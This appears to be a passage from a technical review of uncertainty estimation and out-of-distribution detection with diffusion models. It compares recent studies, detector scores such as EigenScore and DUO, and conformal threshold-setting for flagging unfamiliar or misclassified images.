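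### What the spread of reconstructions measures

A diffusion model can turn signals from an ultrasound or magnetic resonance scanner into an image. The user does not have the true image, so they cannot measure the error. One substitute is to run the model several times with different random noise and measure how much the results vary.

If r_ik is the value of pixel i in reconstruction k, and m_i is the pixel's mean over K reconstructions, the standard deviation is

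s_i = √( Σ (r_ik − m_i)² / (K − 1) )

where the sum runs over the K reconstructions. Computing this for every pixel gives an uncertainty map.

The map leaves out any error that all the reconstructions share. In the toy case, for example, the foreign number 3 comes back as 1 on nearly every attempt. Generating more reconstructions would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same spread.

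Shared errors can come from training data that lack the relevant structure, or from a mistaken model of how the scanner works. If neither problem existed and the sampler were exact, the true image would behave like one more random reconstruction, and the spread would give accurate error bars. Three studies from 2026 compared the spread with the actual error and got very different results.

### Ultrasound: spread that follows the error

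*DiffSOS* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to turn raw ultrasound signals into a map of the speed of sound in prostate tissue. Such maps can help doctors find tumours. To estimate uncertainty, *DiffSOS* makes ten reconstructions from the same signals and computes the variance of each pixel.

They report that areas of high variance correlate strongly with large errors in the average map. They support this with example maps but give no correlation coefficient in the text. Each reconstruction takes 0.29 seconds with ten denoising steps, so ten reconstructions run in sequence would take about three seconds.

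Wu and colleagues tested the spread under favourable conditions, using 1,140 simulated examples and drawing the training, validation and test sets from the same collection. Real scanners and patients would probably introduce errors that the simulation lacks, and all ten reconstructions might share them. They checked whether the variance was high in the right places, but not whether it was the right size. Errors in such maps may cluster at tissue boundaries, so a map of the boundaries would be a useful baseline.

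### Tokamak: error bars that are far too narrow

Nam and Seo (2026) ran a stricter test in *Diffusion prior for KSTAR equilibrium reconstruction under sensor dropout*. KSTAR is a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for fusion research. They reconstructed a map of the electric current in the plasma from magnetic sensors around it.

The sensors leave much of the map undetermined, because it has 4,089 grid points and the 124 available sensor channels can distinguish only 75 independent current patterns from noise. The diffusion model fills in the rest from what it learned in training. Nam and Seo made the problem harder by switching off up to 90% of the channels.

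The reconstructions themselves were good. Their typical distance from the reference stayed between 3.2% and 4.1%, however many channels were missing. A standard reconstruction program was off by 11.9% with 90% of the channels missing.

The error bars were much worse. Nam and Seo used eight reconstructions to compute intervals that should have contained the reference value at 95% of pixels. If the values follow a bell curve, such an interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

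| Intended coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 95% | 43–48% |
| 68% | 18–21% |

The shortfall grew with distance from the training data. Nam and Seo measured how many standard deviations separated the mean from the reference. With all sensors on, the median for validation experiments run among the training experiments was 1.9 times what it should have been. For test experiments further away in the sequence, it was 3.5 times. Making every interval 1.9 times as wide would still have left the test intervals too narrow by a factor of about 1.8.

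Pixels with a larger spread tended to have larger errors, so the spread was somewhat informative. But the intervals were most overconfident where the spread was smallest. With all sensors on, the median ratio of error to spread was 3.62 in the tenth of pixels with the smallest spread and 1.92 in the tenth with the largest. A calibrated ratio would be about 0.75. Nam and Seo conclude that nobody should use the spread as an error bar for these reconstructions.

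The reference was the standard program's output with every sensor, not the true state of the plasma, so how often the error bars contain the true current is unknown. The comparison is still informative because the diffusion model was trained on that program's output and should have reproduced how such maps vary.

### MRI: useful rankings with silent failures

*ReDiff* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports a result between these two. Its model turns brain scans from a cheap, weak MRI scanner into images like those from a standard hospital scanner. It generates four candidates, drops those that differ most from the average, and measures the variance of the rest. Averaging the variance over a slice of the brain gives one score for that slice.

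The score had a rank correlation of 0.594 with the error. Zhang and colleagues defined a failure as a slice in roughly the worst tenth by image fidelity, and the score detected failures with an AUROC of 0.720. Sorting the slices by uncertainty gave the following failure rates:

| Slices, from least to most uncertain | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| First fifth | 4.2% |
| Second fifth | 4.1% |
| Third fifth | 6.5% |
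| Fourth fifth | 10.7% |
| Last fifth | 24.7% |

Checking the most uncertain fifth of the slices would find 49% of the failures, and checking the most uncertain two fifths would find 71%. This ranking would be useful for deciding which slices a person should review first.

Skipping the others would be risky. Zhang and colleagues show examples of what they call silent failures, where the candidates agree but are wrong. By their published rates, about a fifth of all failures fell in the less uncertain half of the slices. The least uncertain tenth had a failure rate of 6.2%, higher than any of the next four tenths.

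They attribute that exception to slices at the top and bottom of the brain, which contain little tissue. Most of the picture is empty in every candidate, so the variance is low, but the fidelity measures become unstable. Low variance can therefore result from a simple image, just as low reconstruction error can on pictures of house numbers. Dividing the variance by the area of tissue might give a fairer score for these slices.

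The design of ReDiff also makes the spread smaller. It drops the most unusual candidates before calculating the variance, and during sampling it weakens changes in unstable regions, partly to make repeated runs more alike. Neither step guarantees that the remaining candidates are closer to the truth, so Zhang and colleagues describe the score as a ranking of relative risk, not a calibrated prediction of error.

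### From an uncertain image to an uncertain answer

None of these three studies measured whether the spread predicts a classifier's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues came closest. They ran a program that outlines brain structures on the reconstructed scans, and the resulting volumes agreed better with those from the real hospital scans than volumes from rival methods did. But they did not test whether the program made more mistakes on slices with high uncertainty.

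An uncertainty map alone is not enough to answer that question, because it does not record how pixels vary together. Suppose a classifier relies on the average brightness of 100 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average has a standard deviation of 0.01 if the pixels vary independently, but 0.1 if they all rise and fall together, and the map is the same in both cases.

The uncertain pixels may also be irrelevant to the answer. Reconstructions could differ in the texture of healthy tissue but show an identical tumour, or they could differ only in the few pixels that determine the diagnosis.

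A more direct method is to run the classifier on every reconstruction and record how often its answer changes. This accounts for both the relationships between pixels and the features that the classifier uses, but it still misses errors that all the reconstructions share. If they all omit a small tumour, the classifier may call the patient healthy every time. Testing the agreement against known diagnoses, separately for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of scan, would show how often that happens.

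## Adding or substituting another measurement from the same diffusion model

Measuring how much a diffusion model's reconstructions vary is slow because the model must run many times. The denoiser's response to small changes in its input contains similar information, and several OOD detectors use this response, or a related quantity, instead of reconstruction error. Their developers tested them only on OOD detection, not on ranking a classifier's mistakes.

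### From the denoiser's response to its uncertainty

An identity that Javid and colleagues credit to Miyasawa (1961) links an ideal denoiser's response to its uncertainty:

Cov(x | x_t) = (β²/α) × ∂D/∂x_t

The left side is the posterior covariance, which describes how the clean images that could have produced the noisy image x_t vary around their mean. The derivative on the right is the denoiser's Jacobian, which measures how much each output pixel changes when an input pixel changes slightly.

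The identity follows from differentiating the mean. Each candidate image x has a weight proportional to p(x) × exp(−‖x_t − αx‖² / 2β²), where p is the density of the training data. A small change in x_t raises the weights of the candidates in the direction of the change. The mean therefore moves further when the candidates are more spread out, and its derivative with respect to x_t is α/β² times their covariance.

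In the toy case with training values −1 and +1, a signal scale of 1 and a noise scale of 0.5, the denoiser is tanh(4y). Its slope at y = 0 is 4, so the posterior variance there is 0.25 × 4 = 1, the highest possible value. At y = 1 the variance is about 0.001. The table compares the average posterior variance with the reconstruction errors given earlier for the same toy case:

| Noise level | Error, ID numbers | Error, OOD number 0 | Posterior variance, ID numbers | Posterior variance, OOD number 0 |
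|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The error reverses the order at the two higher noise levels. Javid and colleagues prove that total posterior variance keeps the correct order at every noise level in their two-sheet example, but the gap shrinks as the noise grows and is only 0.03 at a noise level of 2.

Posterior variance also fails to detect some inputs. Under light noise, both it and the spread of repeated reconstructions are close to zero for the foreign number 3, and only the reconstruction error detects that input. If the training data are Gaussian, the ideal denoiser multiplies every input by the same matrix, so its Jacobian is the same for all inputs and cannot distinguish between them.

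### EigenScore

For a 32-by-32 colour image, the posterior covariance is a matrix with 3,072 rows and columns. Its eigenvalues are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest ones belong to the directions in which the candidate images differ most. Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, use the sum of the largest eigenvalues as an OOD score:

1. Add noise to the image.
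2. Pick a few random directions. Move the noisy image slightly forwards and backwards along each one, and record the difference between the two outputs of the denoiser.
3. Use these differences as the new directions, make them perpendicular, and repeat until they settle on the leading directions.
4. Add up the largest eigenvalues, average over noise draws, and standardise the result with ID images.
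5. Sum the standardised values over several noise levels.

In the 12-pair comparison by Javid and colleagues, EigenScore averaged an AUROC of 0.838 and DDPM-OOD averaged 0.817. EigenScore took 7,000 function evaluations and 9.48 seconds per image.

Shoushtari and colleagues had reported a higher average AUROC for EigenScore, 0.869. About three quarters of the difference comes from one pair of datasets, with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and faces as the OOD set. EigenScore's AUROC on that pair was 0.700 in the original paper and 0.427 in the later one. Shoushtari and colleagues used validation data to choose the number of noise levels and the averaging method. When they fixed both settings for their ablations, the AUROC on that pair fell to 0.448 and the overall average fell to 0.834.

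In those ablations, plain denoising error averaged 0.652. Using one eigenvalue gave an average of 0.840, slightly better than using three. Using ten noise levels instead of five lowered the average to 0.808 and the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 0.778 to 0.627.

The theory behind EigenScore does not establish the guarantee that Shoushtari and colleagues state, that an ID denoiser's error is larger, on average, for OOD images than for ID images. They prove that, on the same OOD images, a denoiser trained on those images has a lower average error than the ID denoiser. The proof does not compare the ID denoiser's errors on OOD and ID images, and the gap decomposition shows that either average can be larger.

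### DiffPath, GEPC and SCOPED

**DiffPath** runs a deterministic sampler from the image towards noise. As Shoushtari and colleagues describe it, the detector uses the size of the denoiser's noise estimates along the way and how quickly they change. Its AUROC averaged 0.784 over the 12 pairs, but the results were uneven. It separated faces from both CIFAR sets almost perfectly when faces were the ID set, but its AUROC was only 0.328 when house numbers were the ID set and faces were OOD. The unevenness may be because it used a single model, trained on faces, for every ID set.

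***GEPC*** (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the denoiser treats an image and a transformed copy consistently. For example, it flips a noisy image, estimates the noise, and flips the estimate back. If the denoiser is consistent, the result matches the estimate for the unflipped image. The score is the squared difference between the two, divided by the size of the original estimate and averaged over seven transformations: no change, two flips, two rotations and two one-pixel shifts. GEPC uses only the noise levels at which this score varies least across ID images, relative to its mean. It also averaged 0.784, with 16 function evaluations per image.

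GEPC seems to depend on flaws in the denoiser. If the training distribution is exactly symmetric, an ideal denoiser is consistent on every input, including OOD ones. In the toy case, tanh(4y) changes sign whenever y does, so a test based on changing the sign would score 0, 1 and 3 all as zero. A useful signal requires training data that are not quite symmetric, or a network that is less consistent on images it was not trained on. Rouzoumka and colleagues rely on the second condition, noting that training barely constrains the network far from its data. The signal could therefore weaken as networks improve.

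**SCOPED** (2025) combines the size of the noise estimate with its curvature, or how fast the estimate changes around the noisy image. Like GEPC, it chooses its noise level from ID data alone. It needs only two forward passes and two evaluations of the denoiser's derivative along a chosen direction, and these can run in parallel. It averaged 0.756, below DDPM-OOD and LMD.

### Two studies with nearly opposite rankings

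Rouzoumka and colleagues also published a comparison, covering nine of the 12 pairs that Javid and colleagues used. It leaves out the three with CIFAR-100 as the ID set. Averaging both studies over the same nine pairs gives very different rankings:

| Method | Average in the comparison by Javid and colleagues | Average in the comparison by Rouzoumka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 0.886 | 0.742 |
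| GEPC | 0.856 | 0.908 |
| LMD | 0.816 | 0.868 |
| DiffPath | 0.813 | 0.918 |
| SCOPED | 0.803 | 0.892 |
| DoSE | 0.726 | 0.928 |

DDPM-OOD leads one column and comes last in the other. DoSE, the older method based on likelihood, does the reverse.

The choice of diffusion model explains part of the gap between the two studies. Rouzoumka and colleagues use one model trained on faces for all the diffusion-based methods they compare, even when the ID images are house numbers or CIFAR-10 photographs. This puts reconstruction error at a disadvantage, because it measures unfamiliarity only if the model was trained on the ID images. But the gap remains when faces are the ID set. With house numbers as the OOD set, DDPM-OOD has an AUROC of 0.636 in one study and 0.992 in the other.

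Rouzoumka and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers, so their table does not independently confirm those results. The 12-pair comparison isn't independent of the EigenScore paper either. The two papers share an author, Shirin Shoushtari, and print identical figures for DDPM-OOD, LMD, DiffPath and the likelihood-based methods, so those figures should count as one set of runs. A difference of a few hundredths between two of these methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

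### How DUO works

Javid and colleagues propose DUO, a detector that uses feature sensitivity alongside reconstruction error. EigenScore measures how the denoiser's output responds to small changes, while DUO measures how a layer inside the network responds. The researchers argue that later layers can weaken or cancel a useful response before it reaches the output. In four pairs they examined, OOD images raised the sensitivity of the best intermediate layers more than that of the output. For house numbers, the output's sensitivity barely rose or even fell.

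A feature's sensitivity to its input can contain information that its values lack. Suppose ID inputs x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the feature equals x, and OOD inputs are spread evenly between 2 and 2.5, where it equals 2(x − 2). The feature's values are then spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both groups, so the values cannot separate the groups. The feature's slope is 1 for every ID input and 2 for every OOD input, so it separates them perfectly.

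DUO computes its score as follows:

1. Add noise to the image at one of three selected noise levels.
2. Draw 32 random directions. Move the noisy image a distance of 0.1 forwards and backwards along each, and record how the activations of the chosen layer change.
3. Find the three strongest patterns in these 32 responses, measured by their eigenvalues, and add up the eigenvalues.
4. Repeat for the other two noise levels, standardise each result with ID images, and take a weighted average.
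5. Compute the pixel error of a single denoising step at five noise levels, standardise each value, and add them up.
6. Standardise both signals again and combine them as S = γR + (1 − γ)J, where R is the reconstruction signal, J is the sensitivity signal and γ is a weight between 0 and 1.

The sensitivity signal needs 3 × 32 × 2 = 192 function evaluations and the reconstruction signal needs five, for a total of 197. Processing an image takes only 0.28 seconds because the evaluations for different directions can run in parallel.

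The researchers use ID images to choose the layer and the noise levels. To choose the layer, they rotate ID images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and flip them upside down, then treat the altered copies as OOD. They pick the layer whose sensitivity best separates the copies from the originals. The chosen layer reached an average AUROC of 0.87 for CIFAR-10 but only 0.73 for CIFAR-100.

To choose the noise levels, they divide the standard deviation of the sensitivity across ID images by its mean at each level. They keep the three levels with the lowest ratios and give more weight to the more stable ones.

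### What each signal contributes

DUO averaged 0.897 over the 12 pairs, the highest of any method in the comparison. Reconstruction alone averaged 0.704 and sensitivity alone 0.856, so most of the improvement over reconstruction came from the new signal. The table shows some of the pairs:

| ID images | OOD images | Reconstruction alone | Sensitivity alone | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
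| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | Faces | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 0.866 | 0.994 |

Sensitivity corrects both reversals on house numbers. Reconstruction is more useful when house numbers are the in-distribution set, where it raises one AUROC from about 0.86 to more than 0.99.

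DUO is weak when CIFAR-100 is the ID set. Its AUROC is 0.657 against CIFAR-10 and 0.544 against faces. By the rough conversion used earlier, it would catch about 14% of CIFAR-10 images and 7% of faces at a 5% false-alarm rate. On faces, sensitivity alone performs at chance, and adding it to reconstruction error makes detection worse. DiffPath reached an AUROC of 0.887 with CIFAR-100 against faces, and SCOPED reached 0.821.

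DUO also scored highest on harder images. It averaged 0.835 on the four near-OOD pairs, compared with 0.794 for EigenScore. On the 64-by-64 ImageNet photographs, it scored 0.952 against house numbers, where DDPM-OOD had scored 0.208, and 0.813 against textures. With a model trained on 256-by-256-pixel faces, it scored 0.999 on both animal faces and microscope images.

All these results come from the group that designed DUO. Repeating the main test with five random seeds changed the average by only about 0.005, so chance variation between runs does not explain DUO's lead. An independent test would be needed to check whether the lead depends on other choices, such as the test images and how well each competing method was set up.

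Javid and colleagues also tried using sample OOD images to choose the layer and noise levels, which raised the average to 0.920. They conclude that better selection could still improve the detector. However, the improvement came from the OOD datasets that had supplied the samples. For CIFAR-100, they used sample faces, and the AUROC on other faces rose from 0.544 to 0.769. The average did not improve on the eight pairs whose OOD dataset was not used for selection.

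### The best weight for two signals

The right weight depends on how far OOD images move each signal. Let Δ_R and Δ_J be the average shifts of the reconstruction and sensitivity signals from ID to OOD images, in ID standard deviations. Let ρ be the correlation between the signals on ID images. With weights a and b, the combined signal separates the two groups by

d = (aΔ_R + bΔ_J) / √(a² + b² + 2ρab)

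The numerator is the shift of the combined signal, and the denominator is its standard deviation on ID images. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number leaves d unchanged, so only their ratio matters. Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives two conditions, where k is a constant:

Δ_R = k(a + ρb)

Δ_J = k(b + ρa)

Solving them shows that a is proportional to Δ_R − ρΔ_J, and b to Δ_J − ρΔ_R. If both are positive, dividing a by the sum of the two gives the best weight for reconstruction:

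γ = (Δ_R − ρΔ_J) / ((1 − ρ)(Δ_R + Δ_J))

If either is negative, the best weight from 0 to 1 is 0 or 1, whichever gives all the weight to the signal with the larger shift.

Suppose OOD images lower the reconstruction signal by 0.5 standard deviations and raise the sensitivity signal by 1.5, and the correlation is 0.2. Then a is proportional to −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8, and b to 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.6. Reconstruction earns no weight. The next table shows the cost of including it anyway, assuming bell curves of equal width:

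| Weight on reconstruction | Separation d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.36 |

Subtracting half of the reconstruction signal from the sensitivity signal does better still, with an AUROC of 0.89. But the detector would then treat high reconstruction error as evidence that an image is in-distribution, which would make it worse at detecting other kinds of OOD images.

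A signal with a negative shift can still deserve a small weight if the two signals are negatively correlated, because their random variations partly cancel. With the same shifts and a correlation of −0.4, the best weight on reconstruction is 0.07. The gain in this example is negligible, but all four correlations that Javid and colleagues measured were negative. They also found that putting some weight on reconstruction improved detection on one pair where reconstruction error was reversed.

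### What ID data can and cannot reveal

A user can measure the correlation on ID images, but the shifts depend on OOD images that the user does not have. DUO estimates the shifts from the same rotated and flipped copies that it uses to choose the layer. For CIFAR-10, the copies gave shifts of 0.439 for reconstruction and 2.629 for sensitivity, with a correlation of −0.096, so the formula gives a weight of 0.206. If the formula predicts a separation of less than one standard deviation, DUO uses only the signal with the larger estimated shift.

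The four ID sets produced these estimates:

| ID images | Estimated reconstruction shift | Estimated sensitivity shift | Weight on reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.439 | 2.629 | 0.206 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.154 | 1.265 | 0.318 |
| House numbers | 0.674 | 1.138 | 0.438 |
| Faces | 2.053 | 1.966 | 0.507 |

Every estimated reconstruction shift is positive, including those for the two CIFAR models. But both models have lower reconstruction error on house numbers, so the estimates have the wrong sign for that OOD set. This did little harm with CIFAR-10, where the weight was small. With CIFAR-100, DUO scored 0.839 on house numbers, compared with 0.899 for sensitivity alone.

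The result for rotated and flipped copies was almost inevitable, because with an ideal denoiser such copies cannot have a lower average reconstruction error than the originals. Rotating or flipping a set of images does not change how hard it is to denoise with a denoiser trained on the transformed images, since the added noise is statistically the same in every orientation. The difficulty term in the gap decomposition is therefore zero, leaving only the mismatch term, which cannot be negative.

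Copies that are easier to denoise can reveal a downward shift in error. Halving the contrast of the standard Gaussian inputs used earlier produces the narrow Gaussian whose error was 0.1875 below the ID error. With photographs, a user could estimate the shifts from blurred and low-contrast copies as well as rotated ones.

If the reconstruction shift is negative for these copies and positive for the rotated ones, its sign depends on the kind of OOD image. The user can't tell from the copies which kind will arrive. With the CIFAR-10 model, equal weights did better than DUO's smaller reconstruction weight on faces (0.918 against 0.872) but worse on house numbers (0.956 against 0.986). A user who expects plain images, such as views through fog, should give reconstruction little or no weight.

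The formula works reasonably well when the shifts are known. Javid and colleagues measured the shifts on real OOD images for 14 pairs and used them to predict the AUROC at each weight. The predictions were off by about 0.037 on average, so most of the difficulty lies in estimating the shifts.

### Likelihood on pretrained features

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that likelihood fails on images because backgrounds, colours and textures dominate it. Their remedy is to pass each image through a pretrained encoder and train a small diffusion model on the features of in-distribution images rather than on pixels.

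Following a deterministic path from the features to noise gives their likelihood. The probability density at the noise end is known exactly. It can be converted into the density of the original features by adding up how much the space around the path expands or contracts along the way.

When Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels, it gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, as Glow did. A diffusion model trained on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier gave the house numbers a lower likelihood than the CIFAR-10 images.

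They then used ImageNet photographs as the ID set and four other collections as OOD sets. The table gives the average AUROC for three encoders trained without labels. The residual score is the size of the PCA residual, which ViM also uses.

| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Residual | Diffusion likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.666 | 0.655 | 0.638 |
| DINO | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.872 |
| DINOv2 | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.932 |

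Changing the encoder changes the average by almost 0.3, while the three scores differ by less than 0.03 for any one encoder. With DINOv2, diffusion likelihood performs best, but only by 0.001 over nearest neighbours, which needs no generative model.

The same pattern appeared in microscope images of tissue, with tumour-free samples as the ID set and tumours as the OOD set. Diffusion likelihood scored 0.894 and nearest neighbours 0.884 with an encoder trained on such images, but 0.613 and 0.608 with DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs.

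Pixel space is evidently a large part of the problem for likelihood, and the feature reconstructions of Yang and colleagues suggest the same for reconstruction error. But these experiments also add information from the encoder's own training, so they do not isolate the effect of leaving pixel space. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, which may well include scenes like those in the OOD sets, and the CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with labels. An encoder trained only on unlabelled ID images would better test whether pixel space alone is responsible.

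The method is practical for someone who already has a suitable encoder. The diffusion model took about 12 minutes to train on one consumer graphics card and scored 1,500 sets of features per second. The method also needs less tuning than the alternatives. Ding and colleagues kept the same diffusion settings throughout, but they had to try ten values for the number of neighbours, and the best number of directions for the residual score varied between encoders.

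## Setting a threshold and choosing between the score and classifier confidence

A user chooses a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. They can set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate using ID images alone, but they can't use those images to estimate what share of OOD inputs the detector will catch.

### A threshold from held-out images

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives the rule from conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive guarantees from held-out data:

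1. Score N held-out ID images, keeping them separate from the images used to train the model or standardise the score.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a false-alarm rate α, take the score at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 1,000 held-out ID images and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 951st-lowest score. A new ID image's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 positions among the held-out scores, and 50 of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is just under 5%. This holds for any score, even a poor one, as long as new ID images come from the same source as the held-out ones.

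Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this guarantee is an average over many possible held-out sets, while a user has only one. The table shows the range that contains the actual false-alarm rate for 19 out of 20 held-out sets when the target is 5%.

| Held-out images | Position of the threshold | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
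| 100 | 96th | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 500 | 476th | 3.3% to 7.1% |
| 1,000 | 951st | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 9,501st | 4.6% to 5.4% |

*ConformalGuard* (2026), which sets such thresholds for language-model classifiers, recommends at least 1,000 examples. With 100 examples and a 1% target, the rate was acceptable on average but could exceed the target on individual held-out sets.

A higher threshold guards against a calibration set whose scores happen to be unusually low. With 1,000 calibration images, setting the threshold at the 962nd-lowest score instead of the 951st keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence, but the detector catches fewer OOD inputs.

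*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that unnoticed OOD images in the held-out set have a similar effect. If 20 of the 1,000 images are OOD and have very high scores, a threshold at the 951st score flags only about 3% of ID images.

A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate may catch nearly all OOD images, or fewer than 5% of them if OOD images tend to score lower than ID images. A user can't tell which is the case from held-out ID images alone. Estimating the share caught requires sample OOD images, and the estimate may not apply to other kinds of OOD images.

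### How many alarms are right

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms if OOD inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the detector catches 80% of them and flags 5% of the ID inputs. It raises 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 14% of its alarms are right. The table shows how this share changes:

| OOD share of inputs | False-alarm rate | OOD inputs caught | Alarms per 10,000 inputs | Alarms that are right |
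|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 80% | 575 | 14% |
| 10% | 5% | 80% | 1,250 | 64% |
| 1% | 1% | 56% | 155 | 36% |
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 506 | 2% |

The third row uses the same detector as the first but with a stricter threshold, assuming the scores follow bell curves, as in earlier sections. The last row shows a detector with an AUROC of about 0.62, close to the best near-OOD result for DDPM-OOD.

A user who processes inputs in batches can set a limit q on the expected share of flagged inputs that are false alarms. Each input gets a p-value of (1 + k)/(N + 1), where k is the number of the N held-out images that score at least as high. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values in a batch of m inputs, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most i × q/m, and flags the inputs with the i smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of false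 alarms at or below q, on average over held-out sets.

The procedure needs many held-out images when OOD inputs are rare. With 1,000 held-out images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. For a batch of 10,000 inputs and a limit of 10%, the procedure therefore flags either at least 100 inputs or none. With 10,000 held-out images, it flags either at least ten or none.

### How the mix of failures changes the choice

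Some alarms on ID inputs are useful because the classifier is wrong about them. A user who wants to catch both mistakes and OOD inputs therefore needs to know how common each is.

The following numbers are invented. A classifier gets 45 of 1,000 ID inputs wrong, and any answer it gives to an OOD input counts as a failure. The AUROCs compare each kind of failure with the classifier's right answers:

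| Score | ID mistakes | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| MSP | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Both kinds of failure are compared with the same right answers, so the overall AUROC is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind. With 100 OOD inputs, it is (45 × 0.55 + 100 × 0.95) / 145 = 0.826 for reconstruction error. The same calculation gives the other values:

| OOD inputs | Reconstruction error, overall | MSP, overall |
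|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.623 | 0.913 |
| 100 | 0.826 | 0.892 |
| 238 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| 900 | 0.931 | 0.882 |

MSP's advantage on mistakes totals 45 × 0.37, and reconstruction error's advantage is 0.07 per OOD input, so the scores tie at about 238 OOD inputs, or 19% of all inputs. Reconstruction error would score better on a benchmark with 900 OOD inputs, but a user who expects 1% of inputs to be OOD would do much better with MSP. If missing an OOD input does ten times as much harm as missing a mistake, and the average gives each OOD input ten times the weight, the tie moves to about 24 OOD inputs.

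*Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024) tested how well the entropy of a classifier's probabilities separated OOD images from ID sets with different shares of misclassified images. The average AUROC was 0.857 when 25% of the ID images were misclassified and 0.652 when all of them were. Treating the first figure as a weighted average over correctly classified and misclassified images implies an AUROC of about 0.925 against correctly classified images alone.

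Anyone who wants to repeat the calculation above should therefore measure OOD detection against right answers only.

### When inputs come from several groups

In the invented example, a score that was better on both mistakes and OOD inputs would be better at every mix. This no longer holds if the ID inputs come from several groups, such as different cameras, each with its own correct and incorrect classifications.

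Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, study this problem. They assume that the proportions of the groups change while the scores within each group stay the same. One of their constructions works as follows for three cameras, each with as many wrong answers as right ones:

| Camera | Score A, right answers | Score A, wrong answers |
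|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 |

Score A ranks every wrong answer above every right answer from the same camera. But when all three cameras are pooled in equal numbers, right answers from camera 3 score higher than wrong answers from cameras 1 and 2, and A's AUROC falls to 0.667. Score B then does better, with an AUROC of 0.708 both within each camera and between cameras. Testing the cameras in pairs would not have revealed the problem, because A's AUROC is at least 0.75 for any mix of two, which is higher than B's. Reconstruction error could fail in the same way if one camera produces busier or noisier images than another.

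Movahhedrad and colleagues also tested how often real comparisons change. They compared four confidence scores, including MSP, on the mistakes of a ResNet-50 classifier. The test images were copies of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of damage at three strengths. With six pairs of scores at each strength, there were 18 comparisons. The researchers found the winners on one part of the images and checked them on another:

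| Grouping of the damage | One score won in every group | Confirmed for every mix | Reversed at some mix | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 families | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 separate kinds | 14 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

The one reversal was at least 0.05 AUROC, which is larger than many of the differences between detectors discussed so far.

Reversals were more common in a set of 11,019 language model answers scored with 35 uncertainty methods. In 239 comparisons, one method beat another on each of four tasks, but in 66 of these the order reversed when the tasks were combined in certain proportions. Some reversals depended on the criterion for judging an answer correct. Converting each method's scores to ranks within each task removed all 66 reversals.

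The study did not test reconstruction error or changes within a group, but the remedy is easy to try. A user with several cameras can replace each image's reconstruction error with its rank among held-out images from the same camera, then repeat the comparison with MSP over the camera mixes they expect.

### When a second signal made the ranking worse

Combining the two scores seems sensible because each may catch failures that the other misses. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested a combination on ID images only, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 that misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images.

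The second signal, feature distance, measures how far an image's classifier features are from the average features of correctly classified images in the predicted class. A logistic regression, fitted on 1,000 separate images, combined this distance with MSP and entropy.

Gogulapati also measured each score's certified coverage, the share of test images accepted under a threshold that guarantees, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong. Unlike a false-alarm threshold, this one requires labelled images, because it limits the classifier's error rate.

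| Score | AUROC for mistakes | Mistakes among the 5,000 most trusted | Coverage, 250 labelled images | Coverage, 500 | Coverage, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Feature distance | 0.822 | 48 | none | none | 62.0% |
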